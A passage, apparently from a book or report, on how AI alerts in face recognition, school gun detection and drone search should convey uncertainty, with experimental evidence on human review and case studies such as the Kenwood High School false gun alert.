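| Verbal scale | "Very unlikely (5–20%)" | One phrase covers a wide range |
| Ranked list | "A (93), B (92), C (92)" | Somebody always comes first |
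| Prediction set | "Gun, phone or umbrella" | It doesn't show which answer is most likely |
| Two-layer map | Colour for risk, hatching for poorly known ground | It takes longer to read |

**Natural frequencies** are usually the best choice for an alert. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, gave people problems that required combining a base rate with a test's error rates. Participants reasoned correctly in 16% of cases with percentages and in 46% with natural frequencies. More than half of the answers were still wrong, so the software should do the calculation and show the operator the result.

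The display should also give the number of past cases, because "0 of 4" is much weaker evidence than "0 of 400" that alerts are usually false. If none of the last four alerts was real, the true share of real alerts could still be above 50%. It is harder to decide which past alerts count as similar. Alerts from the same camera at the same time of day resemble the new alert most closely, but there may be only a handful of them. A sensible compromise is to use the narrowest group with at least a hundred or so cases, and to name that group on the screen.

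**Verbal scales** are common in intelligence work, where analysts rarely have a count of similar cases. The US standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, assigns a range to each of seven phrases. "Likely" means 55–80%, "very likely" 80–95% and "almost certain" 95–99%. Printing the range beside the phrase helps keep readers from attaching their own numbers to it.

The bands are too wide for some decisions, though. The threshold in the earlier armed-stop example was about 98%, so "almost certain" could describe an alert on either side of it. The scale also starts too high for rare events. Its lowest band is 1–5%, but one in 1,050 alerts from the hypothetical school gun detector was real, so a scale for rare events would need several more bands below 1%.

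A ranked list at least shows that there are other candidates. The New York police system described in the 2019 affidavit returned 200 or more candidates. At most one person on such a list can be the culprit, and showing scores next to the names lets an investigator see whether the first candidate stands out. The display should also include "nobody in this gallery" as a possible answer, with an estimate of how often that is correct.

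Conformal prediction produces **prediction sets**, which are longer when the method is less certain. A set with one name means the method found only one plausible answer, while a set with twelve means the photo hardly narrows the search. Long sets carry a risk in enforcement that they don't in a quiz or a medical diagnosis, because police may look into every innocent person listed.

Maps need to show the predicted risk separately from how much is known about it. Suppose two squares in a wildlife reserve each have a 10% predicted chance of snares. Rangers have made 40 finds in 400 patrols of ground like the first, so the true figure is probably between 7% and 13%. Nobody has patrolled ground like the second, where the figure could be 1% or 40%. A ranger planning tomorrow's route might treat the squares alike, but a planner choosing where to gather new data would pick the second.

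If the software merges the two quantities into one colour, rangers can't see that difference. A combined score, like the one in the PAWS patrol formula, may be convenient for choosing a route, but the rangers' map should show each quantity in its own layer.

### Whether showing uncertainty changes decisions

Showing uncertainty is useful only if it helps people make better decisions, and the experimental evidence is mixed. Cohen and colleagues gave the visual puzzles described in the previous section to 100 people in five groups of 20. The group without AI solved 24.6% of them. The other four groups saw the AI's answer, either alone or with a written explanation, a heat map or probabilities, and averaged between 53.5% and 60.5%. The group shown probabilities did best, but the differences among these four groups were small enough to be due to chance.

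People who saw probabilities corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 16.2% for those who read its explanations. That difference was not quite statistically significant across the four groups (*p* = 0.055). The two groups also saw answers from different AI models, so the format may not be the cause.

The researchers then gave 80 people logic questions from the US law school admission test, again with an AI that was right six times out of ten. The table shows the results for three of the four groups.

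| What participants saw | Accepted the AI's correct answers | Corrected its errors | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Showing probabilities seems to have made people more sceptical of the AI whether it was right or wrong. They accepted its correct answers less often, by 7.5 percentage points, and corrected its errors more often by the same amount. If that pattern is real, showing probabilities helps only when the AI is wrong more than half the time. It would help an operator watching a gun detector whose alerts are nearly all false, but it could worsen the decisions of officers whose face alerts are right 99.5% of the time. Groups of 20 are too small to establish this, but a force could test it cheaply with recorded alerts.

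Explanations helped with the logic questions, probably because a reader can follow an argument and find the faulty step, but they did not help with the visual puzzles. In a separate test, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81. Recognising a face or a gun is more like the visual puzzles, so a paragraph explaining a match could make operators more confident without making them more accurate. Showing them the two images side by side would probably be more useful.

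Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, tested a patrol-planning display with 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 people without police experience. In each of eight rounds, participants read investigation notes, picked one of several crime hotspots, saw an AI assistant's choice and made a final decision. The assistant's choice appeared alone or with an explanation in text, pictures or both. The explanations included a confidence percentage.

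No format improved how well participants judged when to follow the assistant. On average, officers picked the correct hotspot in about four of eight rounds, and other participants in about three. Officers who saw both text and pictures reported more trust, averaging 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, versus 41 for the other officers. With only 12 officers across four formats, that difference is weak evidence, but more trust without better decisions would be a bad result for a police force.

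The study cannot show whether the confidence percentage itself helped, because no group saw it on its own. Its design also gave participants little reason to rely on the assistant's apparent quality, because the assistant was right in two of the four rounds in which the researchers rated it highly trustworthy and in two of the four in which they rated it low. The notes were more informative. Someone who followed the notes in areas they described as familiar, and the assistant elsewhere, would have been right in six of the eight rounds. Participants received no feedback between rounds, so they could not learn this.

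Evidence on prediction sets is somewhat more encouraging. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell et al., 2024) describes a randomised trial in which people were more accurate with sets whose length varied with each case's difficulty than with fixed-length sets with the same coverage. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang et al., 2024) compared prediction sets with the model's top answer and with a fixed-length list of its top answers. On easy images, people did no better with prediction sets, and sometimes worse. On images unlike the training data, the sets helped, especially short ones. Neither experiment involved police or rescuers, but a drone operator looking at terrain unlike the system's training data is in a similar position to someone labelling those images.

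Experts who have plenty of other evidence may not be swayed much by an uncertain score. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective US university. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random. The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants. Showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.21).

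The researchers conclude that the officers' decisions hardly depended on which score they saw. But only about 4% of these applicants got in, and the margin of error on the effect runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, so a luckier score could still have raised an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The experiment shows how experts treat an arbitrary score, but it doesn't test whether a warning would help them, because the officers saw no indication of uncertainty.

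A police officer looking at a phone in the street may have only a name and a few seconds, and is likely to depend on the display far more than an admissions officer, who has essays, grades and weeks to decide. Lee and colleagues also cite a study of child-welfare hotline staff, who were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff presumably had information about the family that the score missed. An alert should therefore direct the operator to other information, as well as stating its reliability.

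### A model alert

The email in the Dillon case could have looked like this. The counts and the other candidates' scores are invented, and the rest follows his lawyers' account.

| Part of the alert | Text |
|---|---|
| What the camera recorded | A man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, 2 November 2023. This is a phone photo of a screen. His face is in partial shadow and turned away. |
| What the search returned | 40 candidates. Robert Dillon of Fort Myers, over 300 miles away, ranks first with a similarity score of 93. Three others score 92. The score is not a probability. |
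| How often such results are right | Of the last 100 first-ranked candidates from photos this poor, 4 were the right person. |
| What could be wrong | The culprit may not be in the database. Dillon may only look like him, in which case a witness could make the same mistake. |
| What would settle it | Find out who paid for the man's order. Compare Dillon's face, including any scars, with the original video. |

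The last row matters most because it gives the investigator a way to act on the doubt. Dillon's lawyers believe that the man ordered online or through the restaurant's app, which would have left a payment record, and that police never asked for it. Better still, a system that checked its inputs might have refused the photo and requested the original video. If the system does return a result, all five rows should appear together in the case file and any warrant application, so that nobody can quote the 93 alone.

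A live alert has to be much shorter. For a suspected gun, the screen could show the picture and three lines: "Possible gun, east corridor, 14:02. Of the last 100 alerts like this, 3 were real; most were phones. Check camera 7 now." A cancellation should be at least as prominent as the alert, because staff at Kenwood overlooked one.

### A model search map

In an invented search for a missing walker, the map's heading could give the known facts: "Phone last connected at 15:40 beside the wood. Two drone flights found nobody." Below it, the map could show how accurate past estimates were: "In 40 past searches, areas marked 50–60% contained the person 21 times." Each area also needs its own entry. Before any searching, the walker had a 50% chance of being in the wood, 25% on the moor, 10% in the quarry and 15% anywhere else.

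| Area | Chance now | Search so far | Basis for the estimate | What could be wrong, and what to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 54% | One flight, 30% chance of detection | Many similar cases | Trees may hide the walker from the air. Send searchers on foot. |
| Quarry | 15% | None | Three similar cases | The estimate may be far off. Ask the family whether the walker knows the quarry. |
| Moor | 8% | One flight, 80% chance of detection | Many similar cases | The software may have missed somebody. Have a person look through the drone pictures. |
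| Elsewhere | 23% | None | Few similar cases | The walker may have got a lift. Look for the car and phone relatives. |

On the map, colour could show the current chance, hatching could mark areas with few similar cases, and an outline could mark ground that a team has searched. The quarry would appear pale but hatched, so the leader could see that the low figure is mostly a guess.

The software can also show which uncertainties would change the plan. If the drone's chance of detecting somebody in the wood were anywhere from 10% to 60%, the probability that the walker is there would range from 60% down to 40%, and the wood would still be the most likely place. The leader can therefore send searchers there without knowing the detection rate more precisely. But if the family says that the walker often visits the quarry, and the leader triples the quarry's starting weight, its probability rises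 to 35% and the wood's falls to 41%. If the quarry is also quicker to search, the team should go there first, so the leader should call the family before anyone sets out.

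## Checking an alert before acting and calling off a response

Police forces and schools that use AI alerts usually promise that a person will check each one before anyone acts on it. The check is useful only if the checker can recognise a mistake and everyone who received the alert then learns it was wrong.

### How often people catch a false match

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, measured how well untrained people catch face recognition software's mistakes. They ran four commercial algorithms on passport-style photos of about 2,100 people and, for each one, picked out pairs of strangers it scored as very similar. Each of 801 volunteers then looked at twelve pairs from one algorithm, nine of two strangers and three of the same person. The volunteers did not know what the algorithm had decided.

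The researchers grouped the pairs of strangers by the strictest threshold they would pass. At a false-match rate of 1 in 1,000, the software accepts one in 1,000 comparisons between strangers as a match.

| Pairs of strangers that the software accepts | Volunteers who also accepted them | Effect of a volunteer's acceptance on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| At 1 in 1,000 but not at 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | Multiplies them by about 8 |
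| At 1 in 10,000 but not at 1 in 100,000 | About 10% | Multiplies them by about 6.5 |
| At 1 in 100,000 but not at 1 in a million | 21% | Multiplies them by about 3 |

The volunteers caught most of the mistakes, but they let through more than twice as many at the strictest level as at the loosest. (The paper's discussion says that detection dropped by more than half. It fell from 91.5% to 79%, and it was the errors that more than doubled.)

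The last column shows how much an operator's approval should raise the odds that a match is right. The odds are the chance that a match is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. Volunteers accepted 67% of the true pairs and, at the strictest level, 21% of the false ones, so their approval at that level multiplies the odds by 67 ÷ 21, or 3.2. If one match in ten was right before the check, approval raises the odds from 1:9 to 3.2:9, which means an approved match has a 26% chance of being right. Most of the approved matches would still be wrong, and the volunteers would have rejected a third of the right ones.

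This doesn't justify lowering the threshold. Cutting the false-match rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 removes 99% of the software's false matches. Reviewers then catch a smaller share of the rest, but about one-fortieth as many false matches get past both the software and the reviewers. But an officer who receives an approved alert under the stricter threshold should trust the reviewer's approval less.

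The algorithm also mattered. The paper's measures imply that at the strictest level volunteers accepted about 17% of the false matches from two of the algorithms, 24% from a third and 29% from the fourth, although all four were similarly accurate on their own. These figures rest on three pairs of strangers per algorithm, so the differences may partly reflect those particular faces. A force choosing between products could test its own operators on a few hundred false matches from each.

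Police operators may or may not do better than the volunteers. Training probably helps, but the photos in the experiment were sharp and evenly lit, and control-room operators normally know that the software has declared a match. Three-quarters of the pairs in the experiment were false, which may have made the volunteers suspicious, whereas nearly all of London's live alerts are correct. A force could test its operators by mixing known false pairs into their work and counting how many they catch.

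Having professional examiners check face recognition matches does not prevent every error either. In one of the earlier experiments that Argueta and colleagues review, examiners found the right face about 70% of the time when they looked through eight candidates from a gallery of more than a million passport photos. In others, longer candidate lists led to more false alarms and fewer correct identifications, and newer algorithms made the job harder because their wrong candidates were more convincing. In the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested, the examiner chose the ninth candidate on a list of 243.

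A second reviewer, which the EU's AI Act generally requires for matches of this kind, probably helps less than it seems to. If two volunteers made unrelated mistakes, both would accept only about 4% of the hardest false matches (21% of 21%). But both would see the same two faces, and a pair that fools one reviewer is likely to fool the other.

### The look-alike in the line-up

Investigators often turn next to a witness. Argueta and colleagues tested how well that works by having 104 students judge 622 photo line-ups. A student first studied a photo of a "culprit" and sorted eight more photos until they could tell him apart from other men. After a one-minute break, they saw six faces one at a time and said whether each was the culprit.

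In most of the line-ups, the culprit was replaced by the man whom face recognition software had ranked as most like him in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or 24,000 police photos. For each culprit, the other five faces, known as fillers, were the same whichever gallery the look-alike came from.

| Gallery searched | Picked the look-alike | Picked a filler | Correctly picked nobody | Average confidence of those who picked somebody |
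|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8.17% | 32.21% | 58.65% | 5.80 out of 10 |
| 5,000 | 8.65% | 34.13% | 56.25% | 5.44 |
| 24,000 | 20.19% | 42.31% | 37.50% | 6.18 |

(The first two rows add up to only 99% because the paper gives two slightly different counts of correct rejections for those galleries.)

Police know that the fillers are innocent, so a wrong identification puts only the look-alike at risk of arrest. In a fair line-up, a witness should be no more likely to wrongly pick an innocent suspect than any one filler. With the largest gallery, students picked the look-alike 2.4 times as often as the average filler, compared with about 1.3 times as often with the two smaller galleries.

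The evidence on confidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Confidence was higher with the 24,000-image gallery than with the 5,000-image one, but the difference between the 24,000-image and 500-image galleries could easily be chance. The averages also include students who picked a filler. When the real culprit was in the line-up, 55% of students picked him, and those who chose somebody were clearly more confident, at 7.46. So confidence carries some information, but not enough to make up for a bad line-up.

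Errors also did not rise steadily with size, since the galleries of 500 and 5,000 photos gave nearly the same results. The largest gallery came from a later version of the photo collection, and the researchers used it only in the second half of the experiment, with two new culprits, so some of the jump in errors may have another cause. Still, the software's measure of resemblance between culprit and look-alike rose from 0.18 to 0.25 to 0.41 across the three galleries, which fits the idea that bigger galleries contain closer look-alikes. Police galleries can be far bigger. Michigan's search for the man in the Williams case covered about 49 million photos.

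Real witnesses also have a harder task than the students, who studied several photos and viewed the line-up a minute later. A shop worker may have seen a stranger for a few seconds, weeks earlier.

### Why corroboration has to come from elsewhere

If the culprit is not in the gallery, face recognition software can still return an innocent person who looks unusually like him. A witness who remembers the culprit may then identify the same person because of that resemblance. Both mistakes have the same cause, so the agreement between software and witness is much weaker evidence than it appears.

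Let *a* be the chance of getting a new piece of evidence if the suspect is the culprit, and *b* the chance of getting it if the suspect is an innocent person whom the software picked out. To update the odds that the suspect is the culprit, multiply the old odds by *a* ÷ *b*. Estimating *b* from ordinary innocent people is an easy mistake, and it can make the evidence look stronger than it is. A witness may seldom pick an ordinary innocent person, but may be more likely to pick this one because the software chose him for his resemblance to the culprit.

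The table starts from a match with a 4% chance of being right, which is the figure from the earlier invented example of a poor photo and a statewide gallery. The witness figures come from the line-up experiment with 24,000 images, and the phone figures are invented.

| New evidence | Chance if he is the culprit | Chance if he is a look-alike | Chance that he is the culprit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
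| A witness picks him out | 55% | 20% | 10% |
| His phone was in the town that night | 90% | 1% | 79% |
| His phone was at home, 300 miles away | 10% | 99% | 0.4% |

The witness raises the chance from 4% to 10%. A second witness would be weaker evidence than the first, because the same resemblance could fool both. The phone record can raise or lower the chance far more, because the man's appearance doesn't affect where his phone was. Together, the phone record and the witness give only about 91%, short of the 95% set for an arrest in the ladder of actions. A payment in his name at the scene would probably raise the chance to at least 95%.

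Corroboration has to come from a source that cannot be wrong for the same reason as the alert, such as fingerprints, payment records, phone location or travel records. Another officer's opinion of the two photos does not qualify, and neither does a line-up.

Running a second algorithm is also a poor substitute, because different algorithms sometimes match the same look-alikes. At the strictest level in the experiment on reviewers, Edakoth and colleagues chose three pairs of strangers for each algorithm from almost nine million comparisons, and three of the pairs they chose for one algorithm were also chosen for another.

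Details that the software ignores, such as a tattoo, a scar or the person's height, are useful even when they come from the same video. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant at the time of the carjacking for which Detroit police arrested her. The victim had not mentioned that the attacker was pregnant, but picked Woodruff from a photo line-up. Police had used an old photo of her, although a newer one was available. Prosecutors later dropped the case. Investigators could easily have compared the victim's description with Woodruff.

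The order of the checks also matters, because a witness who has studied a look-alike's photo may later remember that face instead of the culprit's. An investigator can still request phone records after a bad line-up, but cannot restore the witness's original memory.

### A correct plate and a wrong record

Number-plate alerts have a similar weakness. In November 2018, sheriff's deputies in Contra Costa County, California, held Brian Hofer, a privacy campaigner, and his brother at gunpoint after a number-plate reader flagged their rental car as stolen. According to Hofer's lawsuit, police had already recovered the car, but it was still on the list of stolen vehicles.

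The camera had read the plate correctly, but the list contained a mistake. If a deputy had compared the photo with the plate on the road, used a second camera or searched the list again, the result would have been the same match. The deputy could have found the mistake only by checking with somebody who knew about the car, such as the rental company or the police department that took the original report.

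Both checks are necessary because cameras also misread plates. An officer should compare the car's plate number, issuing state and model with the entry, which takes seconds, and the control room should phone whoever made the entry while a patrol car follows. Databases could make this easier by storing a phone number and the date somebody last confirmed the theft. If nobody answers, officers can still make an ordinary traffic stop and ask for the rental agreement, unless they have another reason to think the people in the car are dangerous.

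### Putting the rule into law and into training

Indiana has written part of this rule into law. Under the Indiana Code's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2025), police who used the technology to identify a suspect may not hold a line-up "unless there is other evidence" that the suspect committed the crime. The law took effect on 1 July 2025, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Eyewitness identification procedures* (2025). Because police need the other evidence before they hold the line-up, the line-up cannot serve as the corroboration. Guidelines from the American Psychological Association recommend something similar for all line-ups, whether or not software was involved.

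The law's other safeguards would not protect an innocent suspect who closely resembles the culprit. Police must now tell witnesses that the suspect may not be in the line-up, choose fillers who fit the witness's description and record how confident the witness is (Sanford, 2025, *Indiana Passes First Eyewitness Identification Reform Bill*). In the experiment with students, the look-alikes from the largest gallery resembled the fillers about as much as those from the smaller galleries did. A line-up containing a look-alike from the largest gallery would therefore look fair to anyone comparing the suspect with the fillers, because the bias lies in the suspect's resemblance to the culprit.

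The Indiana rule doesn't specify how strong the other evidence has to be, so a suspect's home address near the scene might be enough. It restricts line-ups but not arrests. Sanford also notes that the law lets an officer who knows who the suspect is run the line-up, and that officer could give hints. An earlier version, the Indiana General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 141* (2025), would have barred such officers from running the line-up and required a recent photo of the suspect.

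British police have long had a rule that a match is only a lead, but according to LBC, the inspectorate's report of November 2026 said that some investigators did not know results were "intelligence rather than evidence". Less experienced investigators often did not understand this, though experienced ones generally did. Biometric Update adds that the less experienced were also more likely to request a search.

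In a Home Office survey of 779 users of the national database, about a third of officers were wrong or unsure about the legal status of a match, and nearly two-thirds of respondents could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. Only 13% of eligible users replied, so the respondents may not be typical. Most existing guidance and training is for the operators who run searches, and the investigators who decide whether to knock on someone's door get much less.

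HMICFRS recommends clearer national standards and better training, especially for investigators. That should help, but new investigators arrive every year and people forget their training. The software could also enforce the rule. Before attaching a match to an arrest plan, an investigator would have to record in the case system what other evidence there is, who supplied it and whether it would exist if the suspect merely looked like the culprit. A supervisor would read the answers. Some officers would type anything to get past the form, but a supervisor or a court could later find the false entry.

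### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

At Kenwood, outside Baltimore, three officials recognised the mistake within two minutes, but police still pointed guns at a 16-year-old, Taki Allen. The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), except the dispatch time, which comes from a lawsuit four students filed in November 2026, as IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* describes it.

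| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Staff receive an alert for a possible gun from Omnilert, the company whose software scans the school's cameras |
| 7:05 to 7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a member of the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
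| 7:21 pm | Police dispatch officers |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Allen had been eating crisps with friends after football practice. Officers ordered the four teenagers to their knees, handcuffed and searched them, and found a crisp packet.

Omnilert's own reviewers had checked the image before 7:04. They passed it on because it closely resembled a gun, according to a company spokesman cited in The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*. According to the lawsuit, the alert carried a 90% confidence rating. The school's reviewers looked at the same event and saw a bag of crisps.

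Under the school system's rules, trained staff in its safety department had the power to confirm or cancel an alert, while principals and other staff received alerts only "for awareness". But a principal could still act on the message. According to Maryland's Inspector General for Education, whose findings The Baltimore Banner reported, the Kenwood alert went to five people in the school system and ten in the county police. The principal opened a link in a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the picture. The investigators noted that somebody zooming in on a phone could easily overlook the cancellation, which arrived as another text. The principal noticed it only after police had cleared the school grounds.

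In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, the students' lawyer says instead that the principal overrode the cancellation. The court has not decided between these accounts, and the difference matters for who is to blame. The design problem is the same under either account, because somebody with no authority to confirm an alert could send police in response to a cancelled one.

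The police department also had the correct information before it sent officers, because one of its staff had helped to cancel the alert at 7:06 and ten of its people had received the notifications. That information did not reach the precinct that took the call at about 7:17 or the officers in the cars. The inspector general found that the school system loses control of alert notifications once police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

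With enough alerts, an oversight like the principal's is close to inevitable. The students' lawyer says the county gets 12 false alerts a day. If 15 people received each one, they would have about 66,000 chances a year to miss a cancellation. Even if they missed one and called the police only once in 50,000 times, that would happen more than once a year on average.

Investigators also could not verify that staff had attended training before the system went live, because the school system had no attendance logs. They recommended that the school system reconsider how many people receive alerts, that staff use the company's app instead of text messages, and that school leaders and police train together twice a year. Fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required a call to the police.

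The inspector general also found no racial bias, reasoning that the software detects objects and does not use race or sex. That reasoning is weak because software can make more mistakes with some groups than with others without any information about race, as the police database test of face recognition showed. Omnilert and the school system could settle the question by comparing how often students of each group set off false alerts when they pass the cameras. No test of the software can answer the family's other question, whether the principal would have called the police about white students.

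Omnilert first said that the system had "operated as designed", according to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*. After the lawsuit, it apologised to the students but said that reviewers had cancelled the alert within about two minutes and that everyone who received it was notified. It added that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The company is right that human review worked and that missing a real gun would be worse than a false alert. But it sent the cancellation as a separate message, which a recipient could miss. That message was only a line of text, while the alert included a picture and a video to hold the principal's attention.

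### Confirming and cancelling an alert

One named person on each shift should have the authority to confirm an alert, with a named deputy if that person doesn't answer within, say, a minute. Others can advise, but that person decides, and the decision goes into a single record that everyone can see. Anyone who disagrees should phone the person who made the decision. This should not stop a teacher who sees a gun from calling the emergency number at once, because the teacher is reporting something seen first-hand rather than passing on a software alert. Callers should tell the police which they are doing.

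Fewer people should receive unconfirmed alerts. A school might still reasonably alert the principal immediately, because the principal could lock the doors a minute or two sooner if the gun were real, and that could save lives. The school should then tell the principal what to do with the alert, for example "Possible gun, under review. Lock the east doors. Do not call the police. Security is deciding now."

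A cancellation should replace the original alert rather than arrive as a separate message. When a recipient opens the original link after 7:06, the screen should show "Cancelled: bag of crisps" across the picture, and the video should not play until the recipient taps to acknowledge the cancellation. The software can keep reminding anyone who hasn't acknowledged it and show the safety team their names so somebody can phone them. At Kenwood, the safety team had 11 minutes to make those calls before the principal reported the alert.

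People also share pictures outside the system. According to the lawsuit, the principal sent the school's police officer a screenshot, which would not have shown the cancellation. Software can print a reference number on the image, along with a warning such as "Unconfirmed at 7:04 pm. Check status before acting", so that anyone who receives it can look up the current status.

Operators should test whether cancellations work. They can send a practice alert containing the word "drill", cancel it two minutes later and measure how long the last recipient takes to acknowledge the cancellation. If that regularly takes 15 minutes, the recipient list is too long or the message is too easy to miss.

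### What the dispatcher tells the officers

Software flagged an image, and the people responsible for checking it rejected it. The report that reached the first officer still described a suspicious person with a weapon, although nobody had seen one. The Baltimore Banner reported in 2025 that, according to police, officers responded "appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time". If that is so, the fault was largely in the information officers received.

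A dispatcher can avoid this by asking anyone who reports an AI alert whether a person has confirmed it and what its reference number is. The dispatcher then looks up the alert's status or phones the safety team, and passes on the answer. For Kenwood, the message might have been: "Unverified camera alert at Kenwood High School. Software flagged a possible gun at 7:04. School security cancelled it at 7:06. No witness has reported a gun." With those facts, the precinct would probably have phoned the principal and sent no officers.

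The reference number should stay with the incident after officers set off, so that a later cancellation also reaches their cars. The first officer arrived six minutes after the principal's report, which was enough time to call the officers back.

### A first response that fits the evidence

The threshold formula shows why police take gun alerts seriously and what the cancellation should have changed. Suppose 1% of alerts involve a real gun, and ignoring a real gun is 1,000 times as bad as pointing guns at innocent students. The threshold for an armed stop is then about a 0.1% chance of a real gun, which the alert alone exceeds.

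Suppose that the reviewers cancel 99% of false alerts and wrongly cancel 1% of real ones. After a cancellation, the chance of a gun falls to about 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the threshold. Even on these cautious assumptions, an armed stop would no longer be justified, but a phone call to the coach would be.

Before anyone has confirmed or cancelled the alert, police can send armed officers without having them point guns at anybody. Drawing guns, like the other steps on the ladder of actions, should be compared with the next less forceful step rather than with doing nothing. Officers could park out of sight, look at the picture and watch the students from behind cover for half a minute. If an officer then saw what looked like a gun, that would be new evidence, much stronger than the alert. The lawsuit alleges that the officers had the picture but did not look at it before they drew their guns.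 If shots had been fired or a witness had reported a gun, officers should not wait to take these steps.

### Calling off a search team

A cancellation can also be wrong, and in a search that may be a worse mistake than responding to a false alert. Suppose a drone's software marks a shape on a hillside that has a 20% chance of being the missing walker, and the operator dismisses it as a rock. If operators dismiss 90% of rocks and 10% of people, the shape still has a 2.7% chance of being the walker. That may well be higher than the chance that the walker is in any other spot of the same size on the map.

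When someone dismisses a drone's alert, the team on its way to the spot can turn back if it has better ground to search. But the mark should stay on the map with a note of who dismissed it and why, so that the drone can pass over the spot again when it is next nearby.

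## Deciding to deploy, keep running or stop

An organisation that has tested a system and trained people to check its output still has to decide whether to use it, and later whether to keep using it. The conditions for stopping are easier to set before the system has produced any arrests or rescues, because afterwards people will want to defend those results.

### The written case

A written case lists what the organisation claims about the system, the evidence for each claim, the results that would force a pause, and the person who accepts the remaining risk. Suppose a police force wants to adopt the live cameras that Essex uses. The table for this example uses real evidence and invented limits.

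| Claim | Evidence | Result that forces a pause |
|---|---|---|
| The cameras rarely flag the wrong person | Four false alerts in 76 deployments in Essex | Three false alerts in any ten deployments |
| They recognise most listed people who pass | 89% in one study, just over half in another | They recognise fewer than 15 of 20 volunteers whom the force puts on the watchlist |
| Operators catch the software's mistakes | None | Operators accept more than four of 20 planted false matches |
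| Police find people they would otherwise have missed | No comparison with ordinary police work | None, but use ends after a year if nobody has made the comparison |

The count of false alerts comes from the Essex force's own review of its cameras, *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026). At that rate, three false alerts in a given ten deployments would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The volunteer test distinguishes well between the two studies' recognition rates, because the cameras would fail it about 2% of the time if they really recognise 89% of listed people and about 94% of the time if they recognise 55%.

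Before going live, the force has to fill each gap in the table's evidence column or have someone accept it in writing. That person should be senior enough to refuse and should not run the project. The Essex review names one detective superintendent as its author, its owner and the officer who authorises deployments, although the force also took advice from an ethics committee and a scientific adviser. The person who signs should see the risk in plain numbers, such as "we expect one false alert every 19 deployments, and we may miss half the people we are looking for".

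The case should lapse when the software, the cameras or the type of place changes, because the evidence may no longer apply. It can also lead to a decision not to deploy. Merseyside Police, for example, have held back from facial recognition because about 300,000 custody photographs were overdue for deletion, according to a Liverpool Echo report cited by Biometric Update.

### What to log

Once the system is running, the log supplies the evidence for every later decision. For each alert it should record:

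- the time, place, score, threshold and software version
- the image or record that the system matched
- what the operator decided, when and why
- what the responder did, including any use of force
- what turned out to be true, and how anyone knows

The log also needs to include denominators, such as the number of faces scanned or the hours of video watched. If an officer leaves a field blank, it should stay blank. The Los Angeles software entered "no action taken" whenever an officer chose nothing, which made missing records look like decisions.

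Essex Police publish more than most forces. In June 2026 their web page listed 16 deployments, apparently all since the restart that April. They total 281,344 faces, 145 alerts, 118 correct interventions, 44 arrests and 49 other disposals. Readers cannot tell from these figures why officers let 27 alerts pass or how at least 25 of the interventions ended. One entry shows an incorrect intervention but no incorrect alert. Officers may have stopped the wrong person after a correct alert, or someone may have recorded a false alert in the wrong box. If the alert was false, the supplier's claim of no false matches since the restart is wrong.

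The denominators are less reliable. The same page gives four false alerts in "more than 108,000 faces scanned", or at most one in 27,000. Jennings gives the same four alerts in 2,586,230 faces, or about one in 647,000. The page also gives the risk of a false alert as "less than 0.2%" and equates this with one in 57,000, which is about 0.002%.

### Outcomes are known only where someone acted

Even a complete log is better at revealing false alerts than missed people, because police usually learn whether an alert was right only by approaching the person. If an operator wrongly dismisses an alert, or the software never raises one, nobody finds out. The Essex software deletes an unmatched face within 0.4 seconds, and the force told its ethics committee that it could not determine whom the algorithm had missed, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025).

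Replaying the video can partly fill this gap. After a false alert in Southend in October 2024, Essex Police reran the footage at a threshold of 40 instead of 55. The live system had raised five alerts, four of them correct. The rerun flagged four more people who looked like people on the watchlist, though the force did not consider this conclusive. If all four extra matches were right, the live system had caught four of the eight people identified. A sample this small is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 16% to 84%, and the rerun would have missed anyone on the watchlist who scored below 40. Still, the result is closer to the Cambridge study's "just over half" than to the National Physical Laboratory's 89%.

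Rerunning the video means scanning thousands of people a second time. Having a few volunteers on the watchlist walk past the cameras at each deployment would measure misses without rescanning everyone.

Search teams have an advantage in learning what the software missed, because rescuers usually find the missing person in the end, whether or not it helped. They can then check what probability the map had given to that spot and whether a drone had already flown over it. A rescue service that logs its flight paths and dismissed detections will learn about its misses almost automatically. The exceptions are people nobody finds, who may be in the places where the software does worst.

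### Two districts with equal crime

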